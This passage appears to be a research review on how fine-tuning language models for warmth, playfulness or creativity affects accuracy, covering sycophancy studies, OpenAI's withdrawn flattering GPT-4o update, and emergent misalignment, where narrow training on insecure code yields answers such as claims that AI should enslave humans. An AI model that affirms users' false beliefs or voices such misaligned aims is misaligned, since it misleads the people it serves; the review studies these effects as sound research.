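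The researchers excluded refusals and abstentions, except on the disinformation questions, where they counted a refusal as correct. This may slightly exaggerate the harm to the Llama models. The original Llama 70B declined 633 of 14,000 medical prompts and the warm version only 50. If all of the warm version's extra answers were wrong, they would add about 4 points to its error rate on MedQA. The other three models declined few medical prompts before or after training, so the exclusion can't explain their losses in accuracy.

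### How much accuracy the models lost

Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on TriviaQA. The average increase of 7.43 points comes from a logistic regression, which estimates the effect of training while allowing for differences between the models and between the tests. The coefficient for warmth was 0.4266, so training multiplied the odds of a wrong answer by e^0.4266, or about 1.53. A model that was wrong on 20% of questions before training would be wrong on about 28% afterwards.

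The researchers also added a personal remark to each question. When the remark expressed sadness, such as the user saying that nothing was going right, the gap between warm and original models grew to 11.9 points. When it expressed admiration for the model, the gap shrank to 5.2 points. Anger, happiness and closeness made no significant difference.

The paper's abstract gives a much higher figure, an increase in errors of 10 to 30 percentage points. The university's announcement, *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes and tell people what they want*, repeats that range. But none of the four tests had an average increase as high as 10 points. The detailed results in the 2025 version show that the range describes the worst combinations of model and message. The table gives the increase in errors, in percentage points, averaged over the four tests.

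| Model | Plain question | Sad user | False belief | Sad user with a false belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.3 | 13.0 | 5.2 | 15.1 |
| Mistral Small | 15.1 | 9.2 | 13.4 | 13.9 |
| Qwen 32B | 9.7 | 20.8 | 13.2 | 27.5 |
| Llama 70B | 4.8 | 11.5 | 4.5 | 10.2 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 2.3 | 6.8 | 6.9 |

On plain questions, only Mistral lost more than 10 points of accuracy. The two Llama models lost that much only when the user was sad. Qwen's loss came closest to 30 points, when the user was both sad and mistaken.

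Sadness made the accuracy loss much larger for Qwen and the Llama models but smaller for Mistral and GPT-4o. The average increase of 11.9 points is therefore a poor guide to how sadness will affect any particular model.

### Agreement with false beliefs

To test for sycophancy, the researchers added a user's wrong answer to questions, for example by asking for the capital of France and saying the user thought it was London. On these questions, the warm models had an error rate 11 percentage points higher than the original models, and 12.1 points higher when the user also expressed an emotion.

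Warm models made more errors even when the user stated no belief, so most of this gap isn't extra sycophancy. In the 2025 analysis, which pools all the kinds of personal remark, warm models made 7.6 points more errors than the originals without a false belief and 11.0 points more with one. A false belief therefore raised the error rate by about 3.4 points more in the warm models than in the originals. In Qwen, for example, a false belief lowered accuracy by 3.8 points before the training (from 82.7% to 78.9%) and by 7.3 points after it (from 73.0% to 65.7%). The researchers also report that warm models were about 40% more likely to affirm a false belief, a figure that seems to include both the general rise in errors and the extra sycophancy.

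### What the controls rule out

**A general loss of ability** is an unlikely cause in the larger models. MMLU scores changed by about 2 points or less in four of the five models, although Llama 8B fell from 63.8% to 55.2%. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, no model lost more than 3 points. A developer who ran only these two tests would have missed most of the loss of accuracy. Neither test includes a user who is upset or mistaken, and on MMLU the model picks an answer instead of writing one.

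Weaker safeguards don't explain the errors either, because the warm models refused about as many harmful AdvBench requests as the originals. The largest change was in Llama 70B, whose refusal rate fell from 95.4% to 93.5%.

Shorter answers explain very little of the drop in accuracy. The warm models' answers averaged 734 characters and the original models' 877, and longer answers were slightly more accurate, by 0.32 points for every 100 characters. After adjustment for length, the warm models' error rate was still 6.99 points higher.

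Another experiment used the same conversations to train models in a "cold" style. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the replies to be direct, concise and unemotional, then trained Qwen, Llama 70B and GPT-4o on the result. The cold models did about as well as the originals or better, ranging from 3 points more errors to 13 points fewer. They made fewer errors than the warm models in every condition, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of conditions.

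According to the 2025 version, the cold rewrites started from the warm ones. If GPT-4o had introduced factual mistakes while making the replies warmer, the cold training data would have inherited many of them. The cold result therefore makes it unlikely that such mistakes caused the loss. It also makes it unlikely that the facts in the conversations were the cause, although unfamiliar facts did cause a loss in Kaplan and colleagues' experiments.

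But cold training itself raised Llama 70B's accuracy on plain questions by 7.1 points, so teaching a model to be direct may improve its answers. Some of the difference between warm and cold models could come from that improvement rather than from any harm done by warm training.

Instructions to be warm can lower a model's accuracy even without fine-tuning. The researchers also put the warmth instructions in a system prompt, without changing the weights. Qwen's accuracy fell by 4.1 points on plain questions and by 9.3 when the user stated a false belief. Llama 70B, however, gained 4.4 points on plain questions and lost accuracy mainly when the user was both mistaken and sad or angry. Ibrahim and colleagues describe the effect of prompting as weaker and less consistent than that of training.

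### Training without a change of tone

The study did not train any model on the original ShareGPT replies. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) added this control in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They built a larger version of the dataset, with 15,870 conversations, and used three models with about eight billion weights. They trained one set of models on the original replies and another on warm rewrites. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

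| Model and test | Before training | Original replies | Warm replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, TruthfulQA | 74 | 65 | 65 |
| Llama 3.1, TriviaQA | 66 | 64 | 60 |
| Llama 3.1, MedQA | 59 | 57 | 56 |
| Qwen3, TruthfulQA | 82 | 73 | 76 |
| Qwen3, TriviaQA | 54 | 49 | 45 |
| Qwen3, MedQA | 66 | 63 | 62 |
| DeepSeek-R1, TruthfulQA | 73 | 70 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1, TriviaQA | 49 | 35 | 44 |
| DeepSeek-R1, MedQA | 68 | 58 | 59 |

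Accuracy fell by an average of 6.3 points over the nine rows with the original replies and 5.9 points with the warm ones. Shi and colleagues conclude that the main cause is distribution shift, a mismatch between the training data and the task. ShareGPT contains long conversations on many subjects, while the tests consist of single questions.

This seriously challenges the warmth explanation, but it doesn't account for the cold models, which were trained on the same kind of conversations and kept their accuracy. Several differences between the studies could explain the conflict. Shi and colleagues used about ten times as many conversations, a higher learning rate and smaller models. They also tested with multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA and MedQA, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues graded free-text answers. No one has yet trained the same models on warm, cold and original replies.

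The new study also provides little evidence on whether warmth increases sycophancy. In its sycophancy test, the model answers questions about philosophy, politics and language research after the user has given an opinion. Before any training, Llama already chose the user's answer 96% of the time, so it could hardly become more agreeable. Shi and colleagues also did not test the ShareGPT-trained models with sad users, for whom the original study found some of its largest losses in accuracy.

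Some of their own results point towards warmth as a cause. When they gave Llama 8B the warm system prompt from the original study, its TruthfulQA score fell from 74.3% to 57.9% and its MedQA score from 55.0% to 42.6%. This model hadn't been fine-tuned, so distribution shift from training can't explain the drops. The comparison prompt included an instruction to focus on accuracy, which may explain part of the gap. A moderately warm prompt lowered the same scores by no more than 2 points, so the strength of the instruction seems to matter.

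Shi and colleagues also question how the original study measured warmth. Its automatic score used GPT-2, a small, older model, to compare how probable a text was after phrases such as "My friend said" and "The stranger said". The score matched people's judgments of which of two answers was more empathetic only 31% of the time. However, empathy is not quite the same as warmth, and Ibrahim and colleagues had also confirmed with human raters that the retrained models seemed warmer.

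### Why warmth might bring agreement with it

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest two explanations, neither of which they tested. People often soften hard truths or tell white lies to protect a relationship, so warmth and agreement may occur together in the human-written text that models learn from. Training a model to be warmer would then also make it agree more. Alternatively, the people who rate answers during post-training may prefer a warm answer to a correct one, and fine-tuning may strengthen a tendency the model already learned from those ratings.

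There is some evidence that models associate a pleasant character with agreement. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai, 2026) used system prompts to give 275 personas to 13 small open-weight models, which then responded to users' opinions. In nine of the models, more agreeable personas agreed with the user more often, with a correlation as high as 0.87 in Llama 3.1 8B. But most models agreed with the user less often when they had a persona than when they had none. Llama's average rate of agreement fell from 36% without a persona to 5% with one. An agreeable character may therefore be more sycophantic than a quarrelsome one but less sycophantic than the standard assistant. The researchers detected agreement by matching keywords, which could miss agreement phrased in a persona's unusual style.

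The evidence about human ratings is stronger. *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models*, a review by Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), reports that Sharma and colleagues found people often give higher ratings to answers that match a user's stated view. It also describes three experiments by Cheng and colleagues, with 2,405 participants, in which advice that validated people's behaviour made them more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair a conflict. Participants nevertheless rated the assistants that gave this advice as more trustworthy. If developers train on ratings like these, they will reward agreement, even unintentionally.

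The warm training examples may also have taught agreement directly. GPT-4o's instructions were to acknowledge and validate the user's feelings, and a model trained on thousands of validating replies might begin to validate claims as well. One answer from the warm Mistral model may reflect this. Asked who resigned as leader of the Scottish National Party in July 2000, it thanked the user for correcting an earlier mistake, although there had been no earlier conversation. It then named John Swinney, but the correct answer is Alex Salmond. The model seems to have learned to write gracious replies without learning when they are appropriate.

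### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew for excessive flattery had a similar fault. OpenAI released it in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says the company wanted the default personality to feel more intuitive and effective. Its longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), says the new model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

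OpenAI blamed a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to the explanation quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, this weakened the influence of the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's tests before release didn't detect the problem. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news summary, reports that some testers thought the model seemed slightly "off", but the company released it because users had responded well in trials.

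Ibrahim and colleagues cite the episode as a sign that the trade-off already affects real products. It fits their explanation about human ratings better than it fits their experiment, which used no ratings in its training data. Rewarding a model for user approval can teach it to agree with users, whatever its tone.

### Attempts to make a model both warm and honest

The simplest approach is to ask for both traits in a system prompt. Shi and colleagues tried a prompt that put accuracy first and allowed warmth only where it would not weaken a correction. Llama 8B scored 79.9% on TruthfulQA with this prompt, compared with 74.3% with the plain one, and it resisted the user's opinion on 22.8% of questions, up from 3.7%. But its empathy score on counselling questions rose only from 3.47 to 3.78 out of 5, while the strongly warm prompt from the original study raised it to 4.67.

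They also trained models to vary their tone with the subject. They collected 4,803 examples covering the same skills as their tests, and GPT-4o wrote the answers. The answers were direct for mathematics, logic and law, firm when the user might be wrong, professional for medicine and safety, and warm for emotional support. For comparison, they trained other models on warm answers to all the same questions.

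Even the models trained on uniformly warm answers lost no more than 3 points on TruthfulQA, TriviaQA or MedQA. This supports the view that the choice of training data matters a great deal. But many of the training examples came from the training portions of these tests, so the models had been trained on similar questions. They also hadn't become much warmer on the counselling test, where Llama's empathy score rose by 0.14 and Qwen's fell by 0.39, though other measures of empathy usually ranked them above both the original and varied-tone models.

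However, uniformly warm training lowered all three models' scores on MASK, a benchmark of honesty under pressure, by 9 to 23 points. MASK checks whether a model will contradict its own stated beliefs when, for instance, a user asks for an article claiming that the moon landings were a hoax. Varying the tone lowered the score by 8 points in Llama and 6 in DeepSeek, but raised it by 20 in Qwen. The experiment had no version of this training without a change of tone, so it can't show how much of the fall was due to warmth.

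Reinforcement learning for empathy also lowered accuracy on some tests. Shi and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5 7B mainly for empathy, as judged by another model. Its empathy score rose from 3.59 to 3.92, while its TriviaQA accuracy fell from 35% to 29% and its honesty score from 26% to 20%. Its TruthfulQA score did not change, and its MedQA score rose by 2 points. This was a single training run, and the reward did not include any check of answers against known facts. Shi and colleagues did not test a reward for both empathy and correctness, which might do better.

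Activation steering is a more direct way to test whether warmth and sycophancy can be separated inside a model. Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, tried to make Llama 2 7B warm without being sycophantic. The original model scored 85.0 for sycophancy and 61.5 for warmth.

| Steering | Sycophancy | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0 | 61.5 |
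| More warmth | 84.5 | 66.0 |
| Less sycophancy | 46.0 | 26.5 |
| Both, with ordinary steering | 51.5 | 30.0 |
| Both, with the directions separated | 51.5 | 43.0 |

Reducing sycophancy removed more than half of the model's warmth, because the steering directions for the two traits overlap. Ogasawara and colleagues then treated the directions as separate axes, so that a change along one would disturb the other less. This recovered some of the warmth, but the model was still much less warm than it was originally. Adding warmth didn't increase sycophancy, perhaps because the sycophancy score was already so high. Llama 2 is also an old, small model, and newer models may represent the two traits more separately.

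### What follows for playfulness

None of these experiments trained a model to be playful. The warm rewrites offered reassurance and validation, and the instructions for writing them didn't ask for jokes. A playful answer can instead tease the user about a mistake. A teasing model might avoid the extra errors if validation causes them, but a playful model would probably still make them if the cause is a casual, friendly manner.

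The cold models show that a large change of style doesn't have to reduce accuracy, at least in the three models tested. But many playful personas are also meant to be warm. Maiya and colleagues' humorous persona is one of them, so it might become more agreeable even if the jokes do no harm.

After warmth training, Llama 8B lost almost no accuracy on plain questions, but its error rate rose by 13 percentage points when the user was sad. A playful model therefore needs testing with users who are upset or mistaken, as well as with plain questions.

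## Whether creativity and factual reliability must trade off

Some researchers argue that language models invent stories and make up facts by the same process. If so, training a model to write more originally would tend to make it less accurate, and training it to be accurate would make its writing duller. Experiments on the internals of two small models support the idea of a shared process. But a study of reinforcement learning found a reward that improved both a model's creative writing and how well it supported its claims, so improving one does not always worsen the other.

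### The argument that the two conflict

*A Survey on Large Language Model Hallucination via a Creativity Perspective* (2024) gives an early version of the argument by comparing hallucination to creativity, which also recombines and extends existing knowledge. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, go further and call creativity and factuality "fundamentally at odds". They reason that a model restricted to what its training data supports could never write anything new, so to improvise it must sometimes choose words for which it has little evidence. Readers see the result as original when they are reading a story, but as false when they wanted a factual answer.

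The temperature setting is a number T that divides every token's score before the model turns the scores into probabilities. Suppose that at T = 1 the most likely token has a probability of 90% and the only alternative has 10%. At T = 0.5 the split becomes 98.8% to 1.2%, and at T = 2 it becomes 75% to 25%. The less likely token might take a story in a fresh direction, but it is probably a mistake when the model is partway through writing a date.

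In *Shakespearean Sparks*, He, Zhang and Cheng (2025) had Llama models answer trivia questions with at least three acceptable answers, sampling 50 answers to each. They counted the distinct correct answers and the share of wrong ones. In Llama 3 8B, both rose as the temperature went from 0.6 to 1.0. However, a higher temperature makes all of the model's choices more random, including those between a right and a wrong fact. A more selective change might add variety without adding errors.

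Mohsin and colleagues put the trade-off in an equation:

A + αC = κ

The proposed equation relates a model's accuracy and creativity to its total capacity, with a weight on creativity. If that capacity is fixed, any gain in creativity must lower accuracy. But the equation is an assumption, with no derivation given. If better training could improve both in a model of the same size, capacity would not be fixed. The argument about novelty also has a gap, because a sentence that appears nowhere in the training data can still be true.

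### Switching off parts of a model

Glazer, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs*, looked for a shared process in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They treated each attention head as one component and split each feed-forward block into four. They then applied mean ablation to one component at a time, replacing its output with its average over a reference set of texts, so that the output no longer depended on the text the model was processing.

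The researchers measured how much each ablation lowered the model's scores on two story tests. In one, the model writes up to five sentences using three given words, such as "petrol", "diesel" and "pump". The "surprise" score depends on how far the meaning shifts between sentences. In the other, called CS4, the model revises a story to meet between 7 and 39 requirements, and GPT-4 judges the result. They averaged each component's ranks on the two tests and picked the ten whose ablation lowered the scores most.

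Finally, they switched off these ten components, again one at a time, while the model answered 2,000 questions from each of TriviaQA and Natural Questions. Several of these ablations raised accuracy well beyond the range they saw when ablating 200 random components. With one attention head switched off, for example, Llama correctly identified the slug-like gangster in *Star Wars* as Jabba the Hutt instead of Greedo, its previous answer. The ablations barely affected how well the models predicted Wikipedia text, so they had not caused general damage.

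This is stronger evidence than the temperature result because the researchers changed one component and left sampling unchanged. But only some of the ten components had this effect, and the detailed results cover only those that clearly outperformed the random ones. The others apparently support storytelling without a comparable loss of factual recall, which suggests the two only partly overlap.

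### Steering towards creativity

Glazer and colleagues also built a steering direction for creativity. They had each model write stories from 50 sets of three words under two prompts. The first was to write an unusual story and avoid the obvious plot, such as filling a car at a petrol station. The second was to write a straightforward story. The direction is the difference in average activations between the two groups of stories. The steering strength is α, and positive values push towards creativity. The table shows TriviaQA accuracy and surprise scores for stories.

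| α | Llama, accuracy | Llama, surprise | Qwen, accuracy | Qwen, surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 54.2% | 0.039 | 50.0% | 0.058 |
| −1 | 51.1% | 0.047 | 49.5% | 0.072 |
| 0 | 50.2% | 0.051 | 45.0% | 0.079 |
| +1 | 46.2% | 0.053 | 37.5% | 0.078 |
| +2 | 44.0% | 0.057 | 33.8% | 0.083 |

Accuracy generally fell as surprise rose, but not in proportion. Steering Qwen towards creativity at α = 2 lowered its accuracy by 11.2 percentage points and raised its surprise score by only 5%. At α = −1, its accuracy rose by 4.5 points and its surprise score fell by 9%.

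Both measures have weaknesses. A story that jumps between unrelated subjects can earn a high surprise score, although earlier research found that the score correlates well with experts' judgments. Steering also raised Llama's score on a different kind of creativity test, thinking of unusual uses for everyday objects, from 19.3 to 28.6. Answers counted as accurate only if they were a single word or phrase that exactly matched a reference answer, so a model steered towards storytelling might get no credit for a correct full sentence. The researchers found that ablation hardly changed the length of answers, but they report no such check for steering.

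They built a second direction from 500 TriviaQA questions by comparing the activations for wrong answers with those for correct ones. The cosine similarity between the two directions was 0.74 in Qwen and 0.69 in Llama, where 1 means identical, 0 perpendicular and −1 opposite.

As a control, the researchers used a direction for positive versus negative film reviews, which should have little to do with either trait. Its similarity to the creativity direction was −0.07 in Llama and −0.46 in Qwen, and its similarity to the hallucination direction was −0.13 in Llama and −0.39 in Qwen. Since even seemingly unrelated directions can have similarities far from zero in Qwen, its 0.74 is weaker evidence of a specific connection between the two traits than Llama's 0.69.

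The two traits could still differ despite these similarities. Squaring the cosine similarity gives the share of one direction's squared length that lies along the other, which is 55% in Qwen and 48% in Llama. By this measure, about half of the creativity direction is independent of the hallucination direction. Researchers could remove the shared part and test whether the rest still makes stories more original, much as Ogasawara and colleagues tried to separate warmth from sycophancy.

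The creative prompts included an instruction to avoid the obvious plot, so the shared part may represent avoiding the most likely answer rather than invention. That can improve a story but will usually reduce accuracy on trivia, where the most likely answer is the best guess.

Both models are small, with seven or eight billion weights, and Glazer and colleagues did not fine-tune either. Their experiments show how creativity and recall interact in two finished models, but not whether different training would have made the two abilities easier to separate.

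### Changing only the reward

In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) used RL to train copies of the same model with different rewards. Their main model was Qwen3-4B, trained on 4,000 prompts, half of which came with a source document. For every prompt, two AI models wrote checklists of the required and optional points a good answer should cover, and a third model merged the lists.

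The rewards combined three scores:

- **Grounding (G)** is 1 if a judge model finds no unsupported or contradicted sentence in the answer, and 0 otherwise. The judge checks sentences against the source document if there is one, and otherwise against general knowledge.
- **Coverage (C)** is 0.8 times the share of required points in the answer. An answer that includes them all can earn up to 0.2 more for optional points.
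- **Preference (P)** is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one written by the original model, and 0 otherwise.

The simplest reward was G alone. Suppose a question has ten required points, and the model can write an error-free answer that covers either two or eight of them. Both answers score 1, so this reward does not favor the fuller one, which carries more risk of an error. Under the mixed reward 0.5G + 0.4C + 0.1P, the short answer scores 0.564 and the fuller one 0.756, before any credit for P.

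The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B. Grounding is the average of G over four tests of long factual answers. The creative-writing win rate is how often GPT-4.1 preferred the model's response to that of a fixed comparison model. One of the rewards also uses F, the number of supported sentences.

| Reward | Grounding | Factual sentences per answer | Creative-writing win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
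| None (original model) | 0.214 | 16.0 | 0.208 |
| G | 0.412 | 11.7 | 0.108 |
| G + 0.1 log(1 + F) + 0.1P | 0.308 | 19.9 | 0.206 |
| 0.5G + 0.5C | 0.258 | 23.0 | 0.180 |
| 0.5G + 0.4C + 0.1P | 0.273 | 24.9 | 0.292 |
| C | 0.097 | 36.0 | 0.376 |

Rewarding grounding alone nearly doubled the grounding score but halved the creative-writing win rate. The mixed reward improved both over the original model, raising the grounding score from 0.214 to 0.273 and the creative-writing win rate from 0.208 to 0.292.

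This result weakens the claim that any gain in creativity must reduce accuracy. The original model had not reached the best combination of the two that it could reach, so training with a better reward could improve both. The trained models still showed a trade-off. The model trained on G alone scored highest on grounding, the model trained on C alone scored highest on creative writing, and the model trained on the mixed reward matched neither score.

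Some of this remaining conflict comes from the all-or-nothing grounding score. One unsupported sentence fails an answer, so longer answers fail more often. If every factual sentence had the same independent chance of being supported, the scores in the table would imply a chance of about 91% for the original model, 93% for the model trained on G, 95% for the one trained on the mixed reward and 94% for the one trained on C. These estimates are rough because the scores are averages over four different tests, but they suggest that the model trained on C scored badly for grounding because it wrote far more, not because its sentences were less reliable.

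Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Rewarding grounding alone raised the grounding score from 0.206 to 0.512 and cut the creative-writing win rate from 0.046 to 0.016. The mixed reward raised grounding to 0.382 and creative writing to 0.058. The 1.2-percentage-point gain in creative writing could easily be noise, and some of the DeepSeek figures in the paper's text differ from those in its results table. The second experiment confirms that the mixed reward can improve grounding without harming creative writing, but provides little evidence that it improves both.

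The creative-writing score measures the preference of a judge, GPT-4.1, rather than originality, and the judge may have scored longer or more complete responses higher. Grounding, or keeping to the evidence, also differs from the factual recall that Glazer and colleagues tested. The mixed reward helped Qwen most on tests that supplied a source document. On LongFact, a set of requests for long factual answers, Qwen's grounding score rose only from 0.17 to 0.22. On biographies written without a source, it fell from about 0.10 to zero, and the other rewards also reduced it to zero or nearly zero. The study therefore shows that creative writing and grounding can improve together, but it leaves open whether creative writing and factual recall can.

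### Training on a word game

In *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards*, Deshpande, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) used RL to train three Qwen3 models on a simplified version of Codenames. One player sees which words on a board are targets and gives a one-word clue, which another player uses to guess them. The reward was the share of targets found, minus penalties for wrong guesses, so nobody had to judge which clues were creative.

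The largest model, with 8 billion weights, improved on 20 of 23 creativity scores, mostly by small amounts. Its accuracy on the science questions in GPQA fell from 61.1% to 59.1%, and it solved 20 of 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, down from 24. The smallest model, with 1.7 billion weights, improved on all four reasoning tests, rising from 41.4% to 47.0% on GPQA.

Deshpande and colleagues conclude that smaller models lose creativity as they gain reasoning ability. But their smallest model also improved on 14 of the 23 creativity scores, including those for understanding jokes and solving practical problems. Its clearest loss was in variety. When the researchers repeatedly asked it for lists of unrelated words, the share of distinct words fell from 20% to 10%.

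The same training can therefore shift the balance in different directions, which would be surprising if the trade-off were fixed across models. However, these tests measured reasoning rather than recall, so they provide little evidence about hallucination. The study also had no comparison model trained on a game without word associations, so some of the gains may come from RL in general.

### Whether reducing hallucination reduces creativity

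If invention and hallucination were one process, methods that reduce hallucination should also make models less creative. Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues (2025), in *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?*, tested three such methods on Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 1 to 70 billion weights. None of the methods involves training:

- **Chain of verification** has the model draft an answer, write questions to check it, answer them and revise the draft.
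- **DoLa** compares a late layer's predictions with an earlier layer's and favours tokens that became more probable in between.
- **Retrieval** adds relevant documents to the prompt.

The researchers measured how varied the wording was in stories and what share of the techniques in computer programs appeared in no human solution. Chain of verification raised these scores in most models, by 5% to 8% for the Llama models' stories and by up to 12.5% for the smallest model's programs. DoLa usually lowered them slightly, with the largest drop, about 8%, in the smallest model's stories. Retrieval, which they tested only on the programs, had no consistent effect, perhaps because it often found unhelpful documents.

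These results are evidence against a single shared process only if the methods reduced hallucination in the models tested, which Banerjee and colleagues did not check. Their story measure is also limited, because Karouzos and colleagues found that a model can tell more similar stories while using more varied wording.

### Creativity that has to be true

Inventing a character and finding an unexpected connection between real things are both creative, but only the second has to be accurate. Wadhwa, Singha Roy and colleagues (2026) built the CREATE benchmark to measure this second kind of creativity. In each of its 931 questions, a model must find as many connections as possible between two things, such as the basketball player Kareem Abdul-Jabbar and any member of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. One valid chain is that Abdul-Jabbar studied at UCLA, which employs the mathematician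 Terence Tao, who is a member.

The score for a set of chains is

Σ γⁱ⁻¹ · fᵢ · dᵢ

Here fᵢ is the strength of chain i, from 1 to 5, based on its weakest link. A link is weak if many other people or things share it, such as two people being citizens of the same large country. If any link is false, fᵢ is 0. The term dᵢ measures how much the chain differs from those already counted, and γ makes later chains count for less. With γ at 0.9, a chain of strength 4 followed by a chain of strength 3 with d at 0.5 scores 4 + 0.9 × 3 × 0.5 = 5.35. If the second chain contains a false link, the total is 4.

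GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 did best of the models tested. When Wadhwa and colleagues also gave credit for false chains, Sonnet's score rose from 13.4 to 19.3 and Gemini 3 Pro's from 10.4 to 18.7. They describe this as a trade-off between factuality and creativity, but crediting false chains can only add to a score, so the rise by itself doesn't show that being truthful made the models less creative.

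Sonnet and Gemini scored about the same for inventiveness when false chains counted, but about 56% of Sonnet's chains were entirely true, compared with 41% of Gemini's. Similarly inventive models can therefore differ substantially in accuracy.

Too much caution also lowers the score, and rewarding abstention can have a similar drawback. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only 8.7, partly because it left out connections that might be false. The judge model also rejected too many links. In a check against human labels, it caught 94% of the false links, but only 52% of the links it rejected were false. Many of its mistakes involved obscure facts, so CREATE probably underrates models that find little-known but true connections.

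### Keeping the two modes apart

A model doesn't need the same balance of creativity and accuracy for every request. Glazer and colleagues suggest designing models with separate creative and factual modes, although they did not test this. The simplest way to do this is to use a low temperature for factual questions and a higher one for fiction.

A prompt can also set the mode, but a vague instruction may do little. When Wadhwa and colleagues told models to explore connections creatively, GPT-4.1's score rose only from 9.4 to 9.9 and GPT-5-mini's hardly changed. The number of true chains stayed about the same, so the instruction did no obvious harm to accuracy.

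Training can teach a model to follow more precise instructions. In *Factuality on Demand*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) let users state how factual an answer must be. A strict requirement should produce a short answer containing only what the model is confident about, and a looser one should allow more detail. They report that training on synthetic examples made models better at meeting the requirement while keeping their answers informative. They measured informativeness rather than creativity, but a similar method might teach models to follow instructions about whether to invent things.

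LoRA adapters would separate the modes more completely. A developer could train an adapter on fiction, load it only for creative requests and answer factual questions with the original weights, so the fiction training could not affect accuracy on those questions. Choosing the right mode would be difficult, though, and the fiction training could still affect the answer to a factual question sent to the adapter by mistake.

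Separate adapters are less useful when one answer must be both inventive and correct, as in a historical story or a joke within an explanation. One option is to write a draft with the creative adapter and then check its claims with the original weights. Chain of verification uses the same order, and it usually increased variety in Banerjee and colleagues' tests. An experiment on adapters would need to measure whether the check removes false claims without removing jokes and deliberate inventions.

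## How far a trained trait spreads

Many people use one fine-tuned model for everything instead of switching adapters, so a trait learned on one topic can appear on others. In the best-studied cases, models that learn to write insecure code or give bad medical advice can also give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Researchers can now estimate how often a model will give unsafe advice or be sycophantic on a new topic from how often it does so on the trained one, but they have not tested this for playfulness.

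### Emergent misalignment

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks. Every example answer was code with a security flaw that no comment mentioned. On new coding tasks, the trained model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time.

The researchers then asked the trained model questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and used GPT-4o to judge the answers. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%. The researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

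Models trained on secure code did not show the effect, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for insecure code, for example for teaching. Since the code was identical, the flaws alone can't be the cause. The researchers suggest that the model picks up the intent implied by the examples, which is harmful only when the user doesn't know about the flaw. The insecure-code models still usually refused openly harmful requests, so the effect differs from a loss of refusals.

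Misaligned answers were more common when a question looked like the training data. Asking for the answer in a Python template raised the rate in all the insecure-code models, including some that had seemed unaffected. Gulati and Raval (2026), in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, found a similar effect after training Gemma 3 4B to give racist answers about photographs of faces. On unrelated questions, its misalignment score was 71 out of 100 when the question included an image and 41 when it was text only. A developer who tests a model in only one format could miss much of the misalignment.

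Smaller open-weight models show the effect too. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) trained four Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on 5,400 examples of subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. Between 17% and 35% of the models' answers to general questions were misaligned. After training on good advice in the same fields, no model gave more than one misaligned answer in 240.

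### The persona explanation

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's activations into features, many of which match a recognizable concept. They found the features that became more active after training on bad code or bad advice, then steered the model with each of them.

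The feature with the strongest effect, which the researchers call the "toxic persona", was most active on pretraining text that quoted morally dubious characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed those answers.

One proposed explanation is that a model learns to imitate many characters in pretraining, including some who would give bad advice. Fine-tuning on examples of bad advice would strengthen such a character, because doing so lowers the loss. The character's other habits would then appear in answers on other topics.

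A model could in principle learn to give bad advice on only one topic. Research summarized in *Follow the Gradient* (2026) suggests that training favours a broader change in behaviour because it is more stable and reaches a lower loss. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried several learning-rate schedules on Qwen2.5-32B. No run produced a model that learned risky financial advice equally well while staying much better aligned elsewhere.

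Several of the ten strongest features that Wang and colleagues found concern sarcasm, such as satirical bad advice and scathing reviews. Steering GPT-4o with them increased misalignment. Vetter and colleagues also found stronger sarcasm features in their misaligned open-weight models. A comic training set of deadpan bad advice might teach a model to give bad advice seriously. Gentle humour may carry less risk, but neither study trained a model on jokes.

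*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) instead proposes that narrow training erodes the alignment a model acquired earlier. Erosion can't be the whole cause, because Betley and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment in a base model, which had no alignment training. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) treats the question as open, since the evidence for each explanation comes from different data, models and training methods.

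Researchers also disagree about how easily training can reverse the effect. Wang and colleagues almost eliminated misalignment in GPT-4o by training it on about 120 examples of secure code. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) at first found a similarly quick recovery, but traced most of it to a difference in length between the good and bad answers. After the researchers matched the lengths, further training could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again.

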